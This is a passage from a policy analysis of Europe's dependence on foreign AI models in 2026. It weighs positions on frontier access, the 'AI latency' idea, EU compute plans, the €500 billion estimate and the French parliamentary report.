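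Caudron is right about translation and paperwork, but his answer on security is weak, because a state can do a good deal of harm with AI before its own interests stop it. He argues that Europe needn't fear being without the best AI, since no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the whole world order. Yet he also warns that the United States could switch off the systems in Europe. It did so for 18 days in June, and the world order did not collapse.

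### What each side assumes about supply

The positions depend on different beliefs about who will offer capable models, and on what terms. Their supporters leave these beliefs partly unstated.

| Position | Assumption about supply | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mensch and Kutylowski | Several labs will have strong models, but outsiders will set the terms | Supported by the June suspension and by the restrictions in Kimi K3's license |
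| Von der Leyen in September, Snabe and Junestrand | Europe can keep buying models close to the best | True for most business uses, unsafe for security |
| Caudron | Older and open-weight models will stay available and good enough | True of published weights, uncertain for future versions |
| "Europe 2031" | A few foreign labs will control the models that matter, so Europe must secure access | Partly true at the frontier, wrong for routine work |

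Von der Leyen's assumption fails when an opponent's model matters as much as one's own. A hospital can summarize its records well with last year's model, but its security staff may have to defend against attackers using this year's. Even Junestrand, when asked, said that getting the newest models later than American companies was of course a competitive disadvantage.

Mensch's argument also assumes that a European lab can stay close enough to the frontier to be a real substitute. Large 4 was roughly seven to eleven months behind in October, and the leaders have since improved their models. That may be close enough for an army that needs a system nobody can withdraw, but it probably won't win back much of the €260 billion, because most companies would still prefer the better American models or the cheaper Chinese ones.

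Building its own frontier models wouldn't end Europe's dependence on foreign companies either. Asked in effect whether Europe could compete without relying on them, Mensch told the deputies that the answer was "obviously no". He wants bargaining power. As Cornelißen points out, a company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris still depends on an outside supplier, and a tender that allows for changing suppliers may protect the company more than a new European lab would.

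An article in Lawfare offers a compromise called "AI latency". The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where a country without a bomb can deter others by being able to build one quickly. Europe would likewise keep the people, chips and institutions needed to produce a "good enough" model if someone cut off its access to the best ones. It could build on open weights it had already downloaded.

This would cost less than competing for the lead, but it would still be expensive. Mistral trained Large 4 in about two months because it already had 3,800 chips, its data and an experienced team. Without them, this could take years. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that frontier expertise builds on itself, and that Europe needs enough technical depth to keep its advantage in applications. So latency would probably require at least one European lab that trains large models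 regularly. That is much less than Mensch wants, but more than von der Leyen seemed to promise in her September speech.

### What the EU has decided

The EU was already paying for both approaches. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. If the model stays near that minimum, it will be less than half the size of Large 4 and about a seventh the size of Kimi K3. Size doesn't directly measure capability, but the project looks more like a public resource for European languages than an attempt to take the lead.

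In late July the Commission launched a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centers, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, which cited Politico. At Mensch's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.7 gigawatts, or 100 megawatts per center. Mistral's own €4 billion commitment should buy roughly the capacity of one center. The Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to triple computing capacity in the EU and increase demand for European cloud services.

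The French parliamentary inquiry that had questioned Mensch adopted its report on 8 July, after 45 hearings. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, the report described the country as "vassalized" by American technology companies and made 18 recommendations and 29 proposals. Mensch had evidently found a receptive audience, though the report does not bind the government.

By November von der Leyen had moved closer to Mensch's position. When she arrived at an EU summit in Dublin on 13 November, she was still talking about using data from Europe's strong manufacturing industry (B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem* (2026)). After the summit, she said Europe needed €500 billion for computing power and for developing top models of its own (trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026)). The money would come from private investors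 and the next long-term EU budget, and she promised a proposal on how to finance it.

The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, and nobody has committed the money. If all of it went into data centers, it would buy 11 or 12 gigawatts at Mensch's price, less than a quarter of what his lower market estimate implies. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, has said that one obstacle to raising it is that American technology companies compete with European firms to borrow in Europe, and European pension funds own a great deal of American technology stock.

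On 30 November an EU envoy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026)). The 18-month deadline falls in May 2028, when Mensch's two years also end.
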